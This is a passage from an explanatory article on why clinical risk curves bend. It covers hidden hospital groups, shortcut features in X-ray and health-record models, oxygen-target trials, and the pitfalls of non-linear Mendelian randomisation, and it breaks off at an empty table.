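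Muscle may also help explain the obesity paradox. *The 'obesity paradox' in patients undergoing transcatheter aortic valve implantation* reviews studies of people who had a heart valve replaced through a blood vessel. It finds the paradox most credible in overweight and mildly obese patients, and attributes it partly to muscle and to where the fat lies. If muscle is the reason, the protection is real, but gaining fat would not provide it. These patients already have a CT scan before the procedure, so researchers could measure muscle and fat separately and see whether BMI still predicts survival after accounting for both.

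## Hidden groups and shortcut features

Even when selection has not removed any patients from the data, a curve can bend if the mix of groups changes along the horizontal axis, as with long-term and acute dialysis patients on the creatinine curve. The groups may also be hospitals, wards, devices or patterns of care. If the model has no input for the group, it attributes the difference in risk to whatever input varies with the group.

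### One curve from two hospitals

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, so risk should rise with it. Suppose two hospitals pool their records, and hospital B treats sicker patients than hospital A:

| Lactate | Risk in A | Risk in B | Share of patients from B | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Middle | 15% | 35% | 60% | 27% |
| High | 20% | 40% | 10% | 22% |

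Risk rises by 5 percentage points per level in both hospitals, yet the pooled curve peaks in the middle. B's patients have a risk 20 points higher at every level, so any change in B's share moves the pooled risk by 20 points times that change. Between the middle and high levels, the pooled risk changes by

5 + 20 × (0.1 - 0.6) = -5 points

With this gap between the hospitals, B's share has to fall by more than 25 percentage points to reverse the rise. If the gap were less than 5 points, no change in the mix could reverse it.

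Drawing a separate curve for each hospital removes the bend. Adding the hospital to the model as an input has nearly the same effect, and the lactate curve then rises. This works because hospital B's excess risk in log-odds is nearly constant, at 1.35 at the low level and 0.98 at the high level, so one hospital term in an additive model can capture most of it. However, the model has no estimate of that term for a patient from a third hospital, and splitting the data leaves fewer deaths from which to estimate each curve. If a bend remains within every hospital, a smaller group such as a ward may still be responsible.

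A flexible black-box model may correct part of the bend even if the hospital is not one of its inputs. Hospitals differ in which tests they order, how they round results and how they code missing values, so the other inputs may reveal where a patient was treated. The lactate curve may then look sensible, but the model relies on a shortcut feature, and its predictions can go wrong when one hospital changes its software.

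### The outpatient-visit curve

Caruana and colleagues found a hidden group in the second dataset of their 2015 study, which they used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The training data covered 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each, and about 9% of patients returned. Some of the strongest predictors were counts of recent visits. A few outpatient visits in the past year raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits lowered it.

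Many of the patients with so many visits were on dialysis. Caruana and colleagues mention one or two visits a week, or only about 50 to 100 a year, but the usual three dialysis sessions a week would make 156. An outpatient visit suggests a health problem for most people but is a routine appointment for someone on dialysis, so a high visit count means something different from a low one. Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk to the care these patients get as outpatients.

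To check this, an analyst can draw one curve for dialysis patients and another for everyone else. If neither curve falls, the changing mix of patients produced the bend. If risk still falls with more visits among dialysis patients, frequent care may be protecting them, or the patients who miss sessions may be the ones who end up in hospital.

The low prediction may well be accurate for that hospital. But if the dialysis unit moved to another provider and its visits no longer appeared in the records, the same patients would seem to have few visits, and the model would predict a different risk for them even though their health had not changed.

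### When doctors order a test

Visit counts are one example of a care-process signal, a trace in the records of what staff did. Laboratory tests leave many others. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals during a one-year period spanning 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they asked whether the test's result or its timing better predicted survival three years later. Timing meant the hour, day of the week and interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

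These are their figures for the white blood cell count, which can be abnormally low or high in serious illness:

| Result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| High | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

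Doctors seldom test a healthy person's blood at 4 am, or twice within a day, so such timing is a sign that someone was worried about the patient. Early-morning tests are mostly for inpatients, which explains part of the link between the hour and survival, but the hour still predicted survival after the researchers accounted for this.

Agniel and colleagues compared all the tests by fitting GAMs that included age, sex and race. Either the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was better for 118 of them (68%). Lactate was one of the 56 for which the result was better. When they predicted readmission within 30 days instead of survival, timing was better for 56 of 70 tests. They deliberately kept the models very simple, with only one kind of test in each. A model that also included the patient's diagnoses and drugs would probably gain less from the timing.

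Leaving the hour of the test out of a model does not remove its influence. The model combines normal counts from 4 am and 4 pm at the same point on the risk curve, so the estimated risk there depends on how many of each the hospital collects. If night tests make up a much larger share of the normal results than of the slightly raised ones, a slightly raised count can look safer than a normal one. That did not happen in Boston, where overall survival was 94.3% with a normal count, 86.7% with a low one and 87.9% with a high one. These combined figures followed the pattern a doctor would expect and did not show how much the timing mattered.

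The number of tests a patient has also reflects how sick they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). An analyst who keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore keeps mostly sick ones.

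More recent models use whole sequences of tests, which gives them more opportunity to pick up these signals. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 laboratory measurements. The researchers acknowledge that doctors test more often as disease gets worse, and often because they already suspect a problem, so they ran control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. A simple version of this check is to train a second model that knows which tests a patient had and when, but not the results. If it predicts nearly as well as the full model, the full model's curves for the test results are weak evidence about physiology.

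Like missing-value indicators, such signals may improve a forecast. But Agniel and colleagues caution that a model built on them might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data.

### A chest drain in place of a collapsed lung

For a model that reads X-rays, an analyst can measure how severe the disease is in each image and plot the model's score against that severity. An X-ray has no ready-made variable such as creatinine to plot, and a curve for a single pixel would be meaningless.

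In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The wider the gap, the more severe the collapse. Doctors often treat it by putting in a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A model trained on these X-rays may learn to recognise the tube, which is easier to see than the thin edge of the lung.

Suppose a model gives every image with a drain a score of 0.8 and every image without one a score of 0.2, whatever the state of the lung. Suppose also that many X-rays of the largest collapses date from before treatment:

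| Width of the gap | Share with a drain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 10% | 0.26 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 80% | 0.68 |
| Over 2 cm | 40% | 0.44 |

The score peaks at a medium-sized collapse. Splitting the images by whether a drain is present produces two flat lines, so within each group the score doesn't depend on the size of the collapse. In the lactate example, the curve rose within each hospital, which showed that lactate did matter there.

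Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues had the measurements needed to test a real model this way in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022). They ran CheXNet, a well-known neural network for chest X-rays, on about 6,250 images from a Munich hospital, of which 1,476 showed a collapse on one side. They calculated AUCs for each size of collapse, including one for the hardest comparison, patients with a collapse but no drain against patients with a drain but no collapse. A model that relies on the lung's appearance should give the first group higher scores.

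| Width of the gap | AUC, collapse without drain against drain without collapse |
|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0.593 |
| 1 to 2 cm | 0.483 |
| Over 2 cm | 0.550 |

CheXNet did little better than guessing here, even for the largest collapses. When all the drains were in patients with a collapse, the AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875. With all patients included, it ranged from 0.722 to 0.818 and was highest for the largest collapses. Someone who saw only the figures for all patients would conclude that the model did best where the disease was easiest to see.

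The drains hardly changed that pattern because a shortcut bends a curve only if its frequency changes along the horizontal axis, and drains were about equally common at every size. They were present in 72% of small collapses, 76% of medium ones and 72% of large ones. At these rates, even the invented model that uses only drains would have average scores of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.63.

The same hospital group found that a different kind of training reduces the problem. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, had people outline the collapse in the training images to show where it was. An earlier version of the algorithm, trained with outlines for about half of the collapses, had an AUC of 0.601 for patients without drains and 0.767 for patients with them. The final version, trained with outlines for all of the collapses, had AUCs of 0.831 and 0.892.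 The outlines may not account for all of the improvement, since the final version was also trained on images from more clinics, including some from the test hospital.

### A hospital marker in place of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, carried out the classic experiment on hospital shortcuts. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and tested it on new images:

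| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone. It could rank most patients in the combined test correctly just by recognising the hospital, since about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai but only 20% of the other images did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within a single hospital. The result in Indiana was about as good as the one within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 probably came mostly from losing the shortcut.

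Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set both hospitals had a rate of 5%, and in others one hospital had 9% and the other 1%. The uneven rates improved accuracy on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

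This shortcut would affect a plot of score against severity in the same way as the drain. If Mount Sinai supplied most of the moderate cases and the NIH most of the severe ones, a network that recognised the hospital could score the moderate cases higher than the severe ones.

### Shortcut detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the chest drain as a test case for shortcuts, even with larger models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They tested MedCLIP, which was trained on both X-rays and medical text, and found a much smaller gap, with AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The small gap is weak reassurance, because a model could raise the score of every image with a drain by the same amount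 without changing how it ranks those images against each other. The comparison that Rudolph and colleagues made, in which only the healthy group had drains, would expose this shortcut.

Such comparisons require labels showing which images contain a drain, and these labels are often poor. Pedersen and colleagues show three images with visible drains that an automatic labeller had marked as having none. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a classifier to label drains in one of its datasets. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on only 60 test images, and the study discarded every X-ray on which the classifier was uncertain.

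Several newer methods try to find shortcuts that nobody has labelled. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on telling normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the main concepts the model used was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language-model agent examines the image patches that most strongly activate one of a model's internal features and judges whether they show the collapsed lung or something else, such as hardware, burned-in text or the patient's position.

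Methods that find shortcuts automatically are not yet dependable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a method that groups images by which parts influenced the model's decision. It had trouble with complex features and with very rare groups. Rare groups, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain, matter most here. The researchers also could not reliably choose between corrected models when the validation data contained too few examples from rare groups.

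Models can use shortcuts that people cannot see. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although doctors generally cannot. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) look for such shortcuts by comparing three models: the disease model under test, a disease model trained on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a model that predicts sex. They rank the regions of the image by their importance to each model. If the tested model's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model can account for, the tested model is probably using sex as a shortcut. The evidence is a correlation, and the analyst has to name the suspected attribute in advance and have data on it.

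### Shortcuts that leave every curve smooth

A shortcut can be present even when every risk curve is smooth and monotone. In the lactate example, suppose hospital B supplies 10%, 30% and 50% of the patients at the three levels. The pooled risks are then 12%, 21% and 30%. The curve rises in the expected direction, but by 18 percentage points instead of the 10 within each hospital.

The pooled curve can rise with lactate even if lactate makes no difference to risk within either hospital. If risk is 10% for everyone in A and 30% for everyone in B, the same shares give a pooled curve of 12%, 16% and 20%. This looks like the expected relationship between lactate and death, so a search for unexpected bends would miss it. The predictions would also be accurate for new patients from the same two hospitals as long as the mix stayed the same. Curves without unexpected bends therefore don't prove that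 a model is free of shortcuts, and an analyst has to look for them in other ways.

### Tests that work without a bend

**Held-out hospitals.** The analyst trains the model on all hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. A useful first step is to calculate the AUC separately within each hospital in the data. The within-hospital AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 would have revealed the problem in the pneumonia model without any images from Indiana.

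A drop in a model's performance at a new hospital can have causes other than shortcuts, such as a different mix of patients or a different definition of the disease. The drop can also be hard to measure. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

A model can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. But networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If either is related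 to the disease in both places, a model can use it and still perform well at the new hospital. A model can also use chest drains this way, since hospitals everywhere use them.

**Predicting the site.** The analyst trains a second model to predict the hospital, ward or device from the same inputs. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs probably contain little site information for the risk model to use. If it does better, the inputs contain site information, but the risk model may not be using it. Retraining the risk model with equal disease rates at every site, as Zech and colleagues did, helps to show whether it is. If the retrained model is less accurate on the original mix of patients but about as accurate at a new hospital, the original model was probably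 using the site.

This test also works on tabular data. An analyst can find which inputs identify the hospital, then refit the risk model without them. If the main clue is a missing-value code or an unusual rounding habit, removing it should discard little medical information. Removing a laboratory value that identifies the hospital because its patients are sicker would discard more.

When the analyst already suspects a cue, the most direct test is to remove or swap it. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters that mark left and right between a COVID-19 image and an image without COVID-19. The marker style more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the other style lowered them. Because any edit might affect the predictions, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which changed the predictions significantly less.

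For a model of patient records, the equivalent is to change the hospital code or the hour of the test and keep the medical values the same. As with other made-up patients, some combinations may never occur, such as a routine check-up with a blood test at 4 am.

Image generators now allow larger edits. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays. All four models they tested, including two large general-purpose ones, also changed their scores for other diseases. In the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

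However, the edits sometimes changed more than the researchers intended. For most conditions, an enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of images when the researchers had asked for something else, and a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart on those images was right to do so. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but the study had no unedited images for comparison, so it is unclear how often radiologists would call a real X-ray unrealistic. The edited images may also contain changes too subtle for a radiologist to notice. An analyst who uses such a tool should therefore also run the images through the generator without adding a disease, and subtract any resulting change in the score.

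## Testing whether a bend is real physiology

A bend that passes the checks for noise, coding, treatment, selection and shortcuts could still have a cause nobody thought to check for. So before accepting it as biology, an analyst also needs positive evidence that patients really are in more danger where the curve is higher.

### Valleys with a known mechanism

Potassium is one of the clearest cases of a bend that reflects real physiology. Heart cells hold far more potassium than the blood around them, and this difference sets the voltage they need to beat properly. Too little or too much potassium in the blood can disturb the rhythm and stop the heart, which explains why the risk of death rises at both ends of the curve. Doctors see both problems in hospitals everywhere, and when they bring the potassium level back to normal, the heart's electrical trace usually recovers too.

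That recovery is the strongest part of the evidence. A mechanism alone is weak support, and so is replication across hospitals that record and treat patients in similar ways. The creatinine peak appeared in data from both the 1980s and the 2010s, and its cause is still unclear.

Even a credible U-shaped risk curve is not reliable at every point. Harm at potassium levels of 2 and 8 mmol/L does not show that 4.2 is safer than 3.7, and samples with burst red cells can still distort the high end of the curve.

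Body temperature is also dangerous at both extremes, since severe cold can stop the heart and extreme heat damages organs. But a pneumonia patient with a temperature of 35.5°C may be too frail to raise a fever, and warming them would not make them less frail. The low temperature would then be a marker of danger, not a cause. A marker is enough to predict risk, but anyone who plans to change the value needs evidence that it is a cause, and the best such evidence usually comes from randomised trials.

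Doctors sometimes act without a trial because the physiology is so clear. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025), in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, point out that nearly everyone with low blood oxygen gets extra oxygen, although no randomised trial has shown that this works. Few people doubt that severe oxygen shortage kills, but it is harder to establish whether too much oxygen also does.

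### Blood oxygen in intensive care

Doctors can measure oxygen in arterial blood as a pressure, or as saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. *Association between administered oxygen, arterial partial oxygen pressure and mortality* (de Jonge, Peelen and colleagues, 2008) studied 36,307 patients on ventilators in 50 Dutch intensive care units. The risk of death had a U-shaped relationship with oxygen pressure in the first 24 hours, even after adjustment for age, severity of illness and the percentage of oxygen in the air patients breathed. Risk was lowest between 110 and 150 mmHg and rose sharply below 67 and above 225 mmHg, according to the review *Hyperoxia in intensive care, emergency, and peri-operative medicine*.

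The bend at the high end could be real physiology, because too much oxygen can injure the lungs. But doctors may also give more oxygen to the patients they are most worried about, and no severity score fully captures that worry.

The increased risk at high oxygen pressures has also replicated poorly. When de Jonge and colleagues used measurements from the whole stay, available for 3,322 patients, only low average pressures were associated with more deaths. The same review describes a study of 152,680 patients that found no extra risk even above 300 mmHg, though it did not adjust for other differences between patients. *Oxygen targets in patients with septic shock* reports that one sepsis study put the safest pressure at 300 mmHg. If the lowest-risk pressure varies that much between studies, a single biological optimum cannot explain all the curves.

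Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025) report the largest completed trial, UK-ROX, in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*. The trial randomly assigned 16,500 patients in 97 UK intensive care units to two groups. Staff gave one group the least oxygen that would keep saturation at about 90%, while doctors gave the other group oxygen as they saw fit.

| | Target of 90% | Usual care |
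|---|---|---|
| Typical saturation | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Typical oxygen pressure | 71.5 mmHg | 79.5 mmHg |
| Died within 90 days | 35.4% | 34.9% |

After adjustment, mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher with the lower target (95% confidence interval 0.7 lower to 2.0 higher). This result makes a large benefit from the lower target very unlikely. The meta-analysis *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* pooled nine trials with 20,447 patients and similarly found a relative risk of death of 1.01 (0.94 to 1.09).

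The LOGICAL trial tested lower oxygen in 1,840 people who were unconscious after a cardiac arrest, according to the American College of Cardiology's *LOGICAL* (2026). The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* reports that 38.2% of the lower-oxygen group had survived in good condition six months later, compared with 39.7% of the others.

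A few trials did find harm from high oxygen. The clearest is HYPERS2S, which *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* describes. Of its 442 patients with septic shock, some got pure oxygen for 24 hours and the rest got enough to keep saturation between 88% and 95%. The organisers stopped the trial early because more patients in the pure-oxygen group had died or had serious complications. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, but HYPERS2S is still better evidence of harm than the observational curves. In another trial, of 726 patients with severe COVID-19, those with an oxygen target of 8 kPa (60 mmHg) had more days alive without life support than those with a target of 12 kPa (90 mmHg).

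### Why a trial of a target does not trace the curve

The UK-ROX result does not refute the Dutch curve. The trial compared typical pressures of 71.5 and 79.5 mmHg, which are close together and both lie between the steep rise in risk below 67 and the lowest risk at 110 to 150. It provided almost no evidence about risk above 225 mmHg. HYPERS2S tested the far right of the curve but could not show where the harm begins.

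A trial also averages over patients who start on different sides of the valley. Suppose the lowest risk is at a saturation of 95%, and that being d points away from it adds 0.25 × d² percentage points to the risk of death. Patients at 91% and 99% then both have a risk 4 points above the minimum. If a trial lowers everyone's saturation by 1.8 points, as UK-ROX did on average, the patient at 99% gains 2.8 percentage points and the patient at 91% loses 4.4. With equal numbers of patients on each side, the average change is

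0.25 × 1.8² = 0.8 percentage points more deaths

That is well inside the UK-ROX confidence interval, so the trial's result fits this fairly steep valley about as well as it fits a flat line.

Trials also test the treatment used to reach a target, not only the value itself. Patients in the lower-target group of UK-ROX received 29% less extra oxygen, but staff could not lower everyone's oxygen level to 90%. Patients in this group spent an average of 40 hours above the target range while breathing ordinary air, with no extra oxygen left to remove. Doctors also excluded patients for whom they thought the lower target was clearly right or clearly wrong, which may have removed some of the people at the ends of the curve.

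A trial would need at least three well-separated targets to test the shape directly, or enough patients to compare the effect at different starting levels. Mega-ROX may partly meet this need. It has enrolled 40,000 patients in 14 countries, according to MRINZ. It compares low targets with deliberately generous oxygen, so its groups should differ more in oxygen exposure than those in UK-ROX. It has not yet reported its main result.

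### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

For many measurements, a trial would take decades or would be unethical. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants instead. For example, some variants slightly raise vitamin D levels. Chance largely determines which variants a child gets from each parent, so people with and without them should be similar in other ways, much like the two groups in a trial. Illness in later life cannot change a person's genes, so reverse causation is also less of a problem.

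The basic calculation divides one association by another:

effect of vitamin D on log-odds of death = (change in log-odds per unit of genetic score) / (change in vitamin D per unit of genetic score)

The genetic score adds up a person's variants, each weighted by how strongly it affects vitamin D. The result is misleading if the variants affect survival other than through vitamin D, or if they are more common in groups that differ in health for other reasons.

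This gives one average effect, just as a trial does. Non-linear Mendelian randomisation is meant to estimate a curve by splitting people into groups with low, middle and high levels and repeating the calculation in each. But splitting them by their measured level creates collider bias. Someone with a low vitamin D level despite inheriting variants that raise it probably has something else keeping it low, such as an illness that keeps them indoors. In the low group, the variants that raise vitamin D would therefore be associated with illness.

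The *residual method* is meant to avoid this by subtracting the part of each person's level that the genetic score predicts, then splitting people by what is left. This works if the variants have the same effect on everyone, but it can mislead if they don't. In an invented example, a variant raises vitamin D by 20 nmol/L on average, but by only 5 in people whose level would be low anyway. A carrier who would have had 40 without the variant has a measured level of 45. The method subtracts 20 and groups this person at 25 with non-carriers whose level really is 25. Those non-carriers are probably frailer and more likely to die, so the variant, and therefore vitamin D, looks protective.

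The same mistake matters less at high levels if people with 70 and 90 nmol/L die at similar rates. The method can therefore make a threshold in the observational data look causal.

The newer *doubly-ranked method* forms groups without subtracting anything. To make ten groups, it sorts people by genetic score into sets of ten with similar scores. The person with the lowest vitamin D in each set goes into group 1, the next lowest into group 2, and so on. The method allows the variants to affect people differently, as long as they would not change how people rank by vitamin D.

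### The vitamin D threshold

Large trials of vitamin D supplements had mostly found no effect on heart disease or death, but they included few people with very low levels. In 2021, a large collaboration reported in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* that genetic evidence supported a benefit in those people. Such a threshold, if real, would have justified giving supplements to people with a deficiency.

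In 2023, the epidemiologist George Davey Smith pointed out a contradiction in the results. For deaths from heart and circulatory disease, the estimated effect was protective in every group but slightly harmful in the whole population. These effects cannot all be real, because an average of protective effects cannot be harmful.

In *Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates*, Burgess (2023) reanalysed data from 333,002 people in the UK Biobank. Burgess had helped to develop the residual method and co-wrote the original paper. With the doubly-ranked method, a unit of genetic score raised vitamin D by 6.8 nmol/L in the lowest tenth of people and by 34.1 in the highest, a fivefold difference. The residual method had hidden this variation by giving estimates close to 19 in most groups.

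These are the odds ratios for death in the lowest tenth:

| Method | Increase in vitamin D | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 10 nmol/L | 0.71 (0.63 to 0.81) |
| Residual, on the logarithm of vitamin D | 40% | 0.86 (0.73 to 1.01) |
| Doubly-ranked | 10 nmol/L | 0.97 (0.75 to 1.25) |

The logarithm helps because a variant that raises everyone's level by the same percentage has a constant effect on the log scale. For someone at 25 nmol/L, 40% is 10 nmol/L, so the rows are roughly comparable. Burgess also found that, within some groups made by the residual method, the genetic score was associated with cholesterol, blood sugar or lung function. The score had none of these associations in the whole population, so the splitting had created them.

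Burgess wrote that one of the original paper's main conclusions was "likely to be misleading" and expressed regret. Accounts of the retraction differ slightly. Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues, including Davey Smith, write in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* (2024) that the journal retracted the paper after others alerted it to the problem. Burgess writes in *Towards more reliable non-linear Mendelian randomization investigations* (2024) that the team reran its own analyses as a routine precaution, got very different answers and retracted the work after long discussion.

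The replacement paper, *Estimating dose-response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease* (Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues, December 2023), again found a threshold in observational data from 500,962 people. The risk of heart disease and stroke rose as vitamin D levels fell below about 50 nmol/L. Genetic data from 386,406 people did not support this threshold. With the doubly-ranked method, the odds ratio for death per 10 nmol/L was 0.99 (0.95 to 1.02) overall and 1.02 (0.82 to 1.27) in the lowest tenth.

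The interval for the lowest tenth still allows an 18% reduction in the odds of death, so the new result does not prove that vitamin D has no effect in people with a deficiency. The variants have their weakest effect on vitamin D in these people, so the evidence is least precise for the group that matters most. Other papers had also used the residual method on vitamin D, and *Non-linear Mendelian randomization publications on vitamin D report spurious findings* (2024) calls for major corrections to them.

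### Impossible effects on age and sex

A negative control is a test on an outcome or exposure where no effect can exist, so any effect it finds reveals bias. BMI, for example, cannot change the sex a person was born with, so Wade and colleagues replaced death with sex in their non-linear analysis of the UK Biobank. The table shows some of their results, converted to odds ratios for being male per extra BMI point, which should all be 1.

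| Group, by BMI | Residual method | Doubly-ranked method |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd tenth | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 4th tenth | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 7th tenth | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 9th tenth | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest tenth | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Taken literally, these estimates would mean that gaining weight makes thin people more likely to be male and heavy people more likely to be female. The ordinary analysis of the whole population gave 1.02, which is also slightly wrong but much closer to 1 than the worst of these estimates.

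Hamilton and colleagues extended the test to age and to other exposures. In the whole population, an extra 1 mmol/L of LDL cholesterol appeared to make people 0.10 years younger, with a confidence interval that included zero. In one group made by the doubly-ranked method, it appeared to make them 5.74 years older (1.79 to 9.63). For vitamin D, the method's estimates for age were mostly close to zero, and there was no clear evidence that effects on age or sex varied between groups. This makes the replacement vitamin D paper more credible than one would expect from the method's results with cholesterol.

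They also used a case where trials indicate the likely answer. More intensive LDL-lowering treatment reduced the risk of heart attack by 36% in trials where patients started above 4 mmol/L, but by only 15% where they started below 2.5 mmol/L. The doubly-ranked method gave the opposite pattern, with the strongest effect in people with the lowest cholesterol. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove this pattern. Hamilton and colleagues called for a pause in publishing results from both methods.

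In the 2024 reply, Burgess accepted that the age and sex results were a serious challenge, but thought selection into the UK Biobank was the likely cause. Only about 5% of the people invited took part, and age, sex and retirement may have affected who agreed. The false associations were much weaker in HUNT, a Norwegian study in which about 70% took part. Burgess advised researchers to adjust for age and sex, and to abandon the analysis if the genetic score was also strongly associated with other characteristics within the groups.

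Burgess argued that the genetic and trial results agree on the main point, which is that lowering cholesterol helps at every level. The trial pattern comes from comparing different trials, whose patients may differ in other ways. A genetic analysis using different variants gave a curve more like the one from the trials.

Burgess was less convincing about triglycerides, another blood fat. A published analysis had found that higher triglycerides multiplied the odds of dying from cancer by 2.57 in the lowest tenth of people and by 0.56 in the next tenth. Burgess replied that two odd results would be expected among more than 100 estimates. But if the first estimate's confidence interval (1.67 to 3.96) were right, chance would produce a result that extreme only about twice in 100,000 tests. Burgess's other explanation fits better. The doubly-ranked method can give very different answers after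 tiny changes to the data, so the interval was probably too narrow. Repeating the analysis many times, each time leaving out about ten people at random, and combining the results should give more accurate intervals.

Critics also questioned whether sex is a fair control for BMI, since the two are related and both affect who joins a study. Wade, Timpson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to: "Importance of method assumptions"*, conceded that "negative control" may have been an unhelpful term. But they maintained that BMI cannot cause sex, and that whatever produced the false result would also affect the analysis of deaths in the same data. Their argument is the stronger one for deciding whether to trust a curve, because the curve is wrong even if selection bias explains the failed test.

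Newer simulations suggest that selection is only part of the problem. *Non-linear mendelian randomization* (2025) reports that both methods can give biased results, in directions that are hard to predict, when genetic effects vary between people and something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. It suggests first testing the method on simulated outcomes, where researchers know the right answer.

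An analyst can use negative controls without any genetic data. If a hospital model shows an unexpected bend for a blood test, the analyst can refit the model with the same inputs to predict something that what the test measures cannot have caused, such as a bone broken ten years before the test. If the same bend appears, it probably reflects which kinds of patients have those results. If it doesn't, the analyst has ruled out only the biases that the two outcomes share.

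### The J-shape for body mass index

Observational curves of death against BMI are often J-shaped, with the lowest risk around a BMI of 25 and a higher risk for thinner people. Genetic studies using the residual method had found a similar curve. Wade and colleagues, who published one of these studies, now consider the shape of their curve unreliable and have the same concern about more than 70 other papers that used the method. They still stand by their finding that, on average, a higher BMI raises the risk of death.

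In *Body mass index and all-cause mortality in HUNT and UK Biobank studies*, Burgess, Sun and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier analysis with the doubly-ranked method, using data from 366,385 people in the UK Biobank and 56,150 in HUNT. The assumption of a constant genetic effect failed here too. In the UK Biobank, the genetic score affected BMI seven times as much in the heaviest 1% of people as in the thinnest 1%.

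The residual method gave strong evidence that the UK Biobank curve was not a straight line (p = 0.0005). The doubly-ranked method gave much weaker evidence of a bend in the UK Biobank (p = 0.064) and almost none in HUNT (p = 0.35). The doubly-ranked curves still had a slight J-shape, with risk rising above a BMI of about 25 in the UK Biobank and about 28 in HUNT. Only some analyses showed evidence that losing weight would harm thin people, mostly below a BMI of 20.

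The evidence still supports harm at high BMI, but harm at low BMI is uncertain. A p-value of 0.064 is not evidence that the curve is straight, especially when the estimates for thin people are so imprecise. Burgess and colleagues report that a simpler family of curves would have smoothed over the uncertain low end and so shown risk rising with BMI throughout. Because illness can make people thin, the lowest groups may also contain many sick people in whom BMI has a different effect.

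A genetic curve describes the effect of small, lifelong differences in weight among volunteers. A patient in intensive care may have lost ten kilograms in two months, so even a reliable genetic curve would not establish what a hospital model should predict.

### Weighing the rival causes

Evidence for one cause of a bend does not rule out the others. This table's middle columns list results that should change an analyst's mind, and the last column lists results that people often mistake for proof.

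| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Leaves it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
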